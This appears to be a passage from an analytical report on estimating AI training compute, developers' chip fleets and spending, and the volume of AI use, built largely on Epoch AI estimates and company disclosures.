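The H100-hours may also cover more training than the 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta describes them as the total for training the model, but its token counts refer only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Six rounds of post-training then teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens of longer passages, and it's unclear whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. If it doesn't, they add at least 5%. Since Meta did not publish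 H100-hours for each stage, outsiders can't say exactly how much each cause contributed.

Estimates from test scores are similar. Epoch AI estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the 405B model's scores when it left that model out of its reference data, and 4.6 × 10²⁵ when it left out the whole Llama 3 family. All of these estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of 3.8 × 10²⁵. However, Llama is an easy case for the test-score method, because Epoch AI chose reference models with the efficiency of the Llama 3 family in mind.

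### How precise are the estimates for closed models?

Epoch AI gives each model a single confidence class, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The class describes the least certain of the model's entries for training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model can therefore be in a low-confidence class because its parameter count is doubtful, even if its training compute is fairly certain.

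The table applies the classes to five models. Epoch AI itself calls GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 speculative, while the other three models' classes follow from its rules and the kind of evidence available.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Class | 90% interval for the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published size and data | Confident | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
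| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports about hardware | Speculative | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | Likely | 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative | 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Public statements by xAI | Likely | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁷ |

The interval for GPT-4 is much wider than the evidence warrants. In July 2023 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published leaked figures indicating that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 95 days at one-third utilisation gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leak also listed 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, and counting operations from those figures gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two estimates agree closely, but this is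 only modestly reassuring because all the inputs come from one leak.

The hardware also sets a ceiling, because 25,000 A100s running at full speed for 100 days could do only 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the upper limit in the table. If the leaked figures are roughly right, GPT-4 belongs in a narrower class. Epoch AI did use a milder label for GPT-4, "low-precision", in its mid-2025 list of large models.

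The uncertainty about GPT-4.5 is more serious, because different methods give different answers. The table's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the mid-2025 list and appears to be based on test scores. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI worked from the hardware, for which it had better evidence. It used satellite images and another group's estimate for a Microsoft site in Arizona, and settled on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, these ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

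Even the low end of the hardware range is 1.7 times the estimate from test scores. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, states that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. That would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits the hardware range well. The test scores may give too low an estimate because OpenAI spent heavily on pretraining and comparatively little on post-training. Data analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer, believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The hardware range is probably the best estimate to use for GPT-4.5.

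The choice of estimate can also affect how many models are counted above a compute threshold. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI names xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. By the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5, released the same month, also exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

GPT-5 doesn't fit into any class, because Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for it and only ranks it below GPT-4.5. Epoch AI ranks it lower because developers changed how they train models. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining by a factor of ten without losing performance.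 In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training needs $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million to get the same result.

OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time when Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and an outsider who had relied on this trend would have been badly wrong. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining alone if the trend had continued.

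Forecasters can treat GPT-4.5's compute as an upper limit for GPT-5's, but the limit depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 they use. It is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on test scores and could be as high as 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP based on hardware.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude Opus 4 by comparing it with other Claude models. It believed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version and that Opus 4, as a larger model, had almost certainly taken more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From this, it estimated a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4. This range spans a factor of 4, while the "speculative" class spans a factor of almost 1,000. Epoch AI's range for a particular model is usually more informative than the class, though in this case each step of the estimate depends on the one before.

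Grok 4 is the largest training run in Epoch AI's data, so its estimate has a large influence on the trend. In a study of the resources used to train it, Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok-3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. With 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. An estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 57%, which is higher than usual. With 8-bit numbers, the implied utilisation would be 29%.

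So either xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, or at least one of the two figures is wrong. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At 30 to 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the H100-hours would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the true figure is near the bottom of this range, the growth rate of the largest training runs would be somewhat lower.

### Reinforcement learning

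Grok 4's utilisation is especially puzzling because xAI used a lot of reinforcement learning, which makes poor use of chips. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok-3. The actual amount depends on how much Grok-3 used. If Grok-3's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would bring that to 10%, but if it took 10%, the increase would make it as large as Grok-3's pretraining.

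In reinforcement learning, the model first writes many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. It writes each answer one token at a time, and the arithmetic units spend most of this stage waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

The difference in utilisation between pretraining and reinforcement learning can distort a hardware-based estimate of training compute. Suppose a developer spends half its chip-hours on pretraining at 35% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 5%. Average utilisation is then 20%, so assuming 35% throughout gives a figure that is 75% too high. The two stages use the same number of chip-hours, but pretraining accounts for seven eighths of the FLOP. It therefore makes sense to report reinforcement learning separately, in both FLOP and chip-hours.

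The formula 6 × *N* × *D* also fails for this kind of training, because the model writes many answers that it never learns from. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 shows how much this can matter, although Meta used a simpler method than reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 10 to 30 answers, a second model picked the best one, and Meta trained on that. Writing takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. If all the answers are equally long, each token of a chosen answer takes between 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 and 30 × 2 + 6 = 66 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 under the formula, even without counting the second model's compute.

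When post-training used only 1% as much compute as pretraining, such errors hardly affected the total. They matter more for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months.

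### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while training on it takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the data therefore takes about 17 times as much compute as the training, but most estimates of the small model's training compute would leave it out. Epoch AI also asks whether the total should include the compute used to train the larger model. There is no obviously right answer, and laws that use compute thresholds have to define what counts.

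Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises the same problem. In one common version, the teacher reads every training token and gives a probability for each possible next token, and the small model learns to match those probabilities. *Scaling with Collapse* estimates the training compute of Google's Gemma 3 12B at 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model itself, 2.46 × 10²⁴ with the teacher's forward passes included, and 5.80 × 10²⁴ with the teacher's own training included as well, which is more than four times the first figure.

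The sums imply that the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, whose training took 3.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Google used the same teacher for several small models, adding the teacher's training compute to each of them would count the same FLOP repeatedly. The largest total is therefore a suitable estimate of the compute needed to create a model like Gemma 3 12B from scratch, but it shouldn't be used when adding up the compute for all the models Google trained.

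The teacher can also belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Chips serving Anthropic's model generated Claude's answers, so any estimate based on MiniMax's hardware would omit that compute. Developers occasionally rule out this kind of help. Dario Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model, which makes Sonnet's training compute easier to interpret.

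### Models built on other models

Many releases start from an existing model. Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in their totals and records the compute for fine-tuning, the additional training, in a separate column. This is sensible for judging one model, because its abilities depend on all its training, but adding up the entries can count the same training more than once. For example, Llama 3.1 405B and the version that Meta tuned to follow instructions share one pretraining run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but adding their totals would give about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

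Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP therefore left out variants of models already counted. Denain and Wu likewise counted each base model only once when they added up what developers spent on final training runs.

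## How much computing power does a developer have, and what is it used for?

A developer uses its chips to train models, run experiments, generate synthetic data and serve customers. Forecasters need to know its total computing power to estimate how much research it can do or how many copies of a model it can run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its totals for several years, and OpenAI gave them in gigawatts of electricity, not in chips. Outsiders estimate the other developers' totals from power figures, cloud bills, chip sales and the data centres themselves.

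### Electric power

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To turn this into chips, an estimator divides it by the power that one chip needs, including its share of everything around it. Suppose that the rest of the server adds 82% to an H100's own 700 watts, which makes 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, and that cooling and other building systems add another 8%. Both percentages are assumptions. Each chip then needs

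700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 = 1,376 W

and 1.9 GW is enough for about 1.4 million H100s.

Epoch AI's figure is higher, about 1.7 million H100e, because it estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power at that point came from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do more arithmetic per watt. Its estimates imply that OpenAI needed about 1,940 watts per H100e at the end of 2023, 1,550 at the end of 2024 and 1,090 at the end of 2025. Using 1,376 watts for all three years would give totals 40% higher than Epoch AI's for 2023 and 20% lower for 2025. It would also put the growth in OpenAI's computing power over those two years at 9.5-fold, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 17-fold.

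It is also unclear whether the 1.9 GW is IT power, which is what the chips, servers and network equipment draw, or the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI meant IT power, since companies in the industry usually quote that figure and it fits better with Epoch AI's estimate from chip-hours. In that case, the calculation above should not include the 8% for the building, and the all-H100 fleet grows to 1.5 million. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, Epoch AI's own estimate would be up to 30% lower, or about 1.2 million H100e.

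Rounding also adds uncertainty, mainly in the early years. The 0.2 GW reported for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, an error of up to 25% in either direction before the estimator makes any assumptions about chips. For 2025, the rounding error is under 3%.

OpenAI's figure presumably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's chips might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, and 50% at most. Both companies' chips should count in an estimate of how many copies of OpenAI's models are running, but not in an estimate of how much research OpenAI can do, because OpenAI doesn't control how they are used.

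### Cloud bills

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so their bills are also evidence of how many they use:

average number of chips = yearly spending / (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

According to media reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. For its study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, with $2 as the general industry level. At $2, the $16 billion would pay for an average of 913,000 H100s throughout the year, compared with 610,000 at $3 and 1.2 million at $1.50.

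This is an average over the year, while the power figure is for its last day, so the two can't be compared directly. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from Epoch AI's estimate of 386,000 H100e at the start of 2025 to 1.74 million at the end, it averaged about 900,000, almost the same as the result at $2 an hour. The match is encouraging but partly luck, because any price between $1.50 and $3 would have been defensible. AI chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so OpenAI may have paid less than $2 an hour per H100e by 2025.

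The capacity and spending figures agree less well for Anthropic. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 70% of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen steeply towards the end of the year. Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap but use more power than Nvidia's newest chips for the same computation. Both explanations are plausible, though a competitor's memo is not an ideal source for Anthropic's capacity.

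Prices also differ a lot between contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of neighbouring Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour. The actual price is lower because the contract includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic pays a large premium. An estimator who assumed the usual $2 here could greatly overestimate the number of chips.

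### Data centres

xAI is the easiest developer to estimate from its buildings, because it did most of its work in two of them. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both in Memphis, held around 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adds an allowance for smaller sites that xAI reportedly owned or used in Portland and Georgia.

When a developer rents computing power from many companies, counting buildings gives only a minimum for how much it has. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana housed Trainium2 chips for Anthropic equivalent to around 500,000 H100s, but Anthropic rented many more chips from Amazon and Google at other sites. Observers also can't tell from above who is using a building. Colossus 1 looked the same after xAI had rented it to Anthropic.

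### Chips sold, operational, owned and used

Chip makers' sales are the best evidence for the world's total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of these chips were running by then. A chip maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, months before a cloud company switches the server on. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, though by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks.

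The typical delay between a chip's sale and its operation is unknown, so Epoch AI calculates the operational total for delays of one and two quarters. With a one-quarter delay, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, equivalent to about 16 million H100s. With a two-quarter delay, the total was about 12 million.

The choice has a surprisingly large effect on some forecasts. Epoch AI's latest estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined use at 2.9 million H100e, which is 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million. At the growth rates in the earlier example, adding three months to the assumed delay between sale and operation moves the forecast date at which the two developers can no longer increase their share a year earlier.

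AI developers don't necessarily own the computing power they use. Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 4 million if chips took three months to install, and Meta owned about 2.3 million without allowing for installation time. OpenAI owned very little, even though it may have used more computing power than any other AI developer. Forecasters need usage figures to judge which company can build the next large model, and ownership figures to judge who could cut off a developer's supply.

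Some owners hide their chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring some in. Epoch AI published an estimate of their number in April 2026. Smuggled chips distort the totals for particular countries and companies, because the recorded buyer no longer has them and the real holder has reason to hide its cloud bills and electricity use. They don't distort the world total much, because the manufacturer still recorded the revenue from selling them. Even a small part of the world total can matter for a single developer. If a company secretly held a million H100e, that would be 5% of all the chips ever sold, but about as much as Meta's leading AI lab used at the end of 2025.

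### Five developers compared

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last column shows the top of each 90% interval divided by the bottom.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Top / bottom |
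| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres. The lower end of the interval is almost exactly the amount those two sites held.

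The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide for a different reason. Outsiders know fairly well how many chips Google and Meta own, but not how much of that capacity goes to their leading AI labs. Google says that about half of its compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business. That half includes chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. The other half includes systems that have little to do with DeepMind, such as those that recommend videos. If Google had 4 million H100e in operation, DeepMind's compute was

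2 million + Gemini for cloud customers − Google's other internal uses

Google has not published how much computing power went to Gemini for cloud customers or to the other internal uses. If Gemini for cloud customers took 0.3 million H100e and the other internal uses took 0.7 million, DeepMind had 1.6 million, close to Epoch AI's median. If Gemini for cloud customers took 0.7 million and the other internal uses took 0.3 million, DeepMind had 2.4 million, which is near the top of the interval and well above the median for OpenAI.

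Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Third parties estimated in mid-2025 that this work and frontier AI each used about half of Meta's compute. Half of 2.3 million is 1.15 million, slightly above the median in the table. The split probably changed soon afterwards, since Meta began to prioritize frontier AI in late 2025. Meta also signed large contracts to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Around a fifth of the computing power Meta owned came from AMD chips, and Epoch AI isn't sure what Meta uses them for.

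The table doesn't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power, because their intervals overlap almost entirely. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, yet Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind". If the errors in the two estimates were independent and the true values roughly lognormally distributed, the probability that OpenAI had more would be about 92%. That is high, but it leaves some doubt, particularly about whether Anthropic was well behind. The ranking would be more certain if some errors affected both estimates in the same direction, as a wrong assumption about what companies mean by a gigawatt could.

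The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI concluded in May, from an earlier set of estimates, that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's compute. This still holds if chips take one quarter to install, since 6.1 million is 38% of the world's 16 million H100e. If they take two quarters, the share is 51%.

### How much goes to final training runs?

The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025could have done 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, in about nine days at 35% utilisation. Unless OpenAI was training far larger models, it must have used most of its compute for other things.

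Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's 2024 spending was divided, using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors that September. These gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was amortised (spread across the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI then combined training and research into a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

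Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models took about 9.6% of this, or $480 million. The amortisation assumption makes little difference. Amortising over three years instead of two would make the share 8%, and not amortising at all would make it 12%.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 matters more because that model accounts for most of the $480 million. It cost around $390 million if we take the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of training and the hourly price. If the much lower compute estimate from the model's test scores were right, its cost would fall to about $110 million, and final training runs' share of spending would fall to roughly 4%. OpenAI's investor figures also included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Even if GPT-4.5 cost twice as much, more than 80% of the money would be left for everything else, so it is still safe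 to say that final runs took a small part of it.

Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
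| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period that began one quarter later, since a developer pays for training some months before a release. For most models they had an estimate in FLOP, which they converted into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

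The number of chip-hours is the training compute divided by the computation each chip performs in an hour. For example, 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H800s, which peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s, takes 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation and costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu's ranges are 15 to 35% for utilisation and $1.50 to $3 for the price, so the same training run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

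Denain and Wu give two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% and 1 to 10%, and only their code could show which one produced the published shares. For a model that spent a tenth of its FLOP on reinforcement learning, moving from the middle of the higher range to the middle of the lower one would raise the cost of the whole run by 44%. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai are therefore less certain than their decimal places suggest.

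MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

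One might expect developers behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy methods that others paid to discover. MiniMax's spending fits this theory, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu sensibly draw no conclusion from three companies.

These figures are all shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for errors. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of the money, but they would account for about 18% of the FLOP if its other research had half their utilisation.

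The training compute of released models is therefore a poor measure of research compute. A developer could double its experiments without training a larger model, and outsiders who look only at released models would see no change. Many forecasts assume that final runs take a constant share of research compute, but nobody can test this yet because each of the three companies has provided data for only about one year.

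### Research and serving customers

OpenAI's investor figures imply that inference accounted for about 26% of its compute spending in 2024. In 2025 the company split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. If inference's share had kept growing, research would soon have used less compute than inference. But Anthropic's accounts show that the split doesn't shift toward inference at every developer.

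Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Hindustan Times reports from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion.

The remaining $6.57 billion covers research, training, free use of Claude and Claude's use inside the company. Tom's Hardware estimates, without a breakdown from Anthropic, that free access cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of all compute spending, for training, research and internal use. The same method gives at least 52% for the first half of 2025. By these estimates, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew faster than its spending on customers, while OpenAI was moving towards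 inference.

This split is uncertain because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool for all purposes and doesn't disclose how it decides which costs belong to research and which to customers. It also says that customers wanted more computing power than it had, so the low share for customers may partly reflect a shortage of chips. A company with more chips might have divided them differently.

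The research category also includes a good deal of inference. When Claude writes code for Anthropic's engineers, it does the same kind of computation as when it writes code for a customer, but the cost counts as research and development. That cost could be large. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. A forecaster who treated the whole $5.93 billion as training and experiments would overestimate both.

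### Anthropic's third quarter

On 2 November Anthropic added third-quarter results to its prospectus. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.9 billion for the quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, which agrees with earlier reports. In all of 2025 these expenses were $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes.

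These figures are provisional. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited. Anthropic also warns on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, that the information in the prospectus may change.

Spending on compute rose much faster than the number of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, which implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion, 78% more than in the first quarter. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion worth of the third quarter's compute under short-term contracts, which the filing states "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts.

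The size of the premium for short-term compute substantially affects any estimate of how many chips Anthropic uses. At $2 per H100-hour, $9.86 billion would pay for an average of 2.2 million H100e during the quarter. If the short-term compute cost $4 an hour and the rest $2, the same money would pay for 1.7 million, 25% fewer. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute in the near future, so for now its spending is a worse guide to its computing power than it was in 2025.

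That should change as Anthropic's long-term contracts begin to deliver compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes one project, Anthropic Direct, as dedicated infrastructure that the company says will let it replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity. In total, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Before the amendment gave this total, Tom's Hardware added up the deals described in the prospectus and got $782 to 807 billion, but its sum mixed guaranteed minimum payments with upper limits and estimates.

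Commitments give forecasters rare direct evidence about future compute. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion in commitments before December 2030. If these commitments were all it spent on compute, and that spending grew smoothly from the third quarter's pace, spending would grow by roughly 50% a year. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, its computing power would roughly double annually.

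Doubling every year is fast, but slower than the fourfold annual growth OpenAI achieved through 2025. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts before 2030, so a forecaster could reasonably expect its growth to be faster than doubling. Anthropic could also cancel some of its existing contracts. For instance, either side can end its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

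## How can the volume of AI use be estimated?

A developer's chips limit how much AI it can run, but they don't show how much people use it. Forecasters can measure use in several ways, depending on what they need to know. The number of users shows how many people a faulty update could reach. The number of requests shows how often people and programs call on a model, which a forecaster needs to convert a failure rate into a number of failures. The number of tokens shows how much material the models process, so it is the measure closest to cost. The number of copies running at once shows how much AI work goes on in parallel, which matters to anyone supervising it. The share of work that AI does shows how far an organisation depends on it.

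These measures can give very different impressions of the same activity. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief executive said that the company's heaviest user goes through about 100 billion tokens a month. That person counts as one user but goes through about 39,000 tokens every second. Writing them all at 40 tokens a second would take almost 1,000 copies of a model running continuously. The real number of copies is probably much smaller, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, mostly re-read text they already have.

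The measures also grow at different speeds. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the Gemini app went from 400 million monthly users to over 900 million in a year, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold. The average user therefore sent about three times as many requests. AI's share of work can be even less informative about volume. For example, knowing that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code isn't enough to work out how much code there was or how many copies of Claude wrote it.

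### What the company figures count

User counts depend on the period and on which products the company includes. *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (Engadget, 2026) reports Altman's statement that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than 20%.

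In July 2026 OpenAI also announced more than a billion "active users". *OpenAI supera la soglia del miliardo di utenti attivi* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports that the figure covered ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, business tools and the API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. September's figure of 1.2 billion is a different count, so the increase from July's billion doesn't measure growth. Adding OpenAI's users to Google's would count many people twice. Some users also never asked for AI, because Google displays summaries called AI Overviews above its search results. About 2.5 billion people see them each month.

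Request counts can also mislead when they include requests to systems other than a model. OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* gives a figure of 22 million requests a second, or 1.9 trillion a day, for OpenAI's storage platform. That is 1,900 a day for each of a billion users, far more than people could be typing as questions.

Google publishes the longest series of token figures. Pichai's totals for May of each year are consistent with two totals for 2025 in CRN Asia's *Google’s CEO Pichai on six key product areas for business users*. Google reports API traffic per minute, which the table converts to traffic per 30-day month. The API figures come from Rijo, both of Pichai's speeches, including *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), and *google earnings q4 2025*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz.

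| Date | Tokens a month, all Google products | Tokens a month, API for Google's own models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 300 trillion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 820 trillion |
| July 2026 | – | 950 trillion |
| October 2026 | – | 1,380 trillion |

The API alone now processes slightly more than all of Google's products did a year ago. Its traffic grew about 4.6-fold over that year, while the Gemini app's users grew about 1.5-fold.

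These rates are easy to convert incorrectly. Tunguz describes 10 billion tokens a minute as an annualized rate of over 430 trillion, but that is the amount for one month. Anyone who used 430 trillion as the annual total would underestimate the traffic by a factor of 12.

If Google's total for May 2026 includes the API and the company's internal developer tools, the API made up about 26% of it and the internal tools about 3%. The rest presumably went to search, the Gemini app and other products. Divided among the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews, the total would be 43,000 tokens per person per day, which would take more than two hours to read. Most of it must therefore be input, hidden reasoning, images, video or work that software passes to other software, rather than text that people read.

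Pichai doesn't say how the total divides between input and output, or whether it includes cached tokens, which are tokens whose processing the system has stored so that it needn't repeat it. Agents make this matter a great deal. Suppose that an agent starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions, works in 50 steps, and adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step. If it reads the whole record every time, it takes in

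1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1.275 million tokens

although the record contains only 51,000 different tokens at the end. With caching, the model does most of the arithmetic just once for each of the 51,000. Two companies could do identical work and publish token counts that differ by a factor of 25.

Developers can also change the token count by training their models differently. A reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens before a short answer. By contrast, AGI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to complete tasks more directly, with fewer tokens. Google's total doubled between May and July 2025, which would be hard to explain by new users alone. Token counts are therefore better evidence of the load on a company's systems than of how much useful work those systems do.

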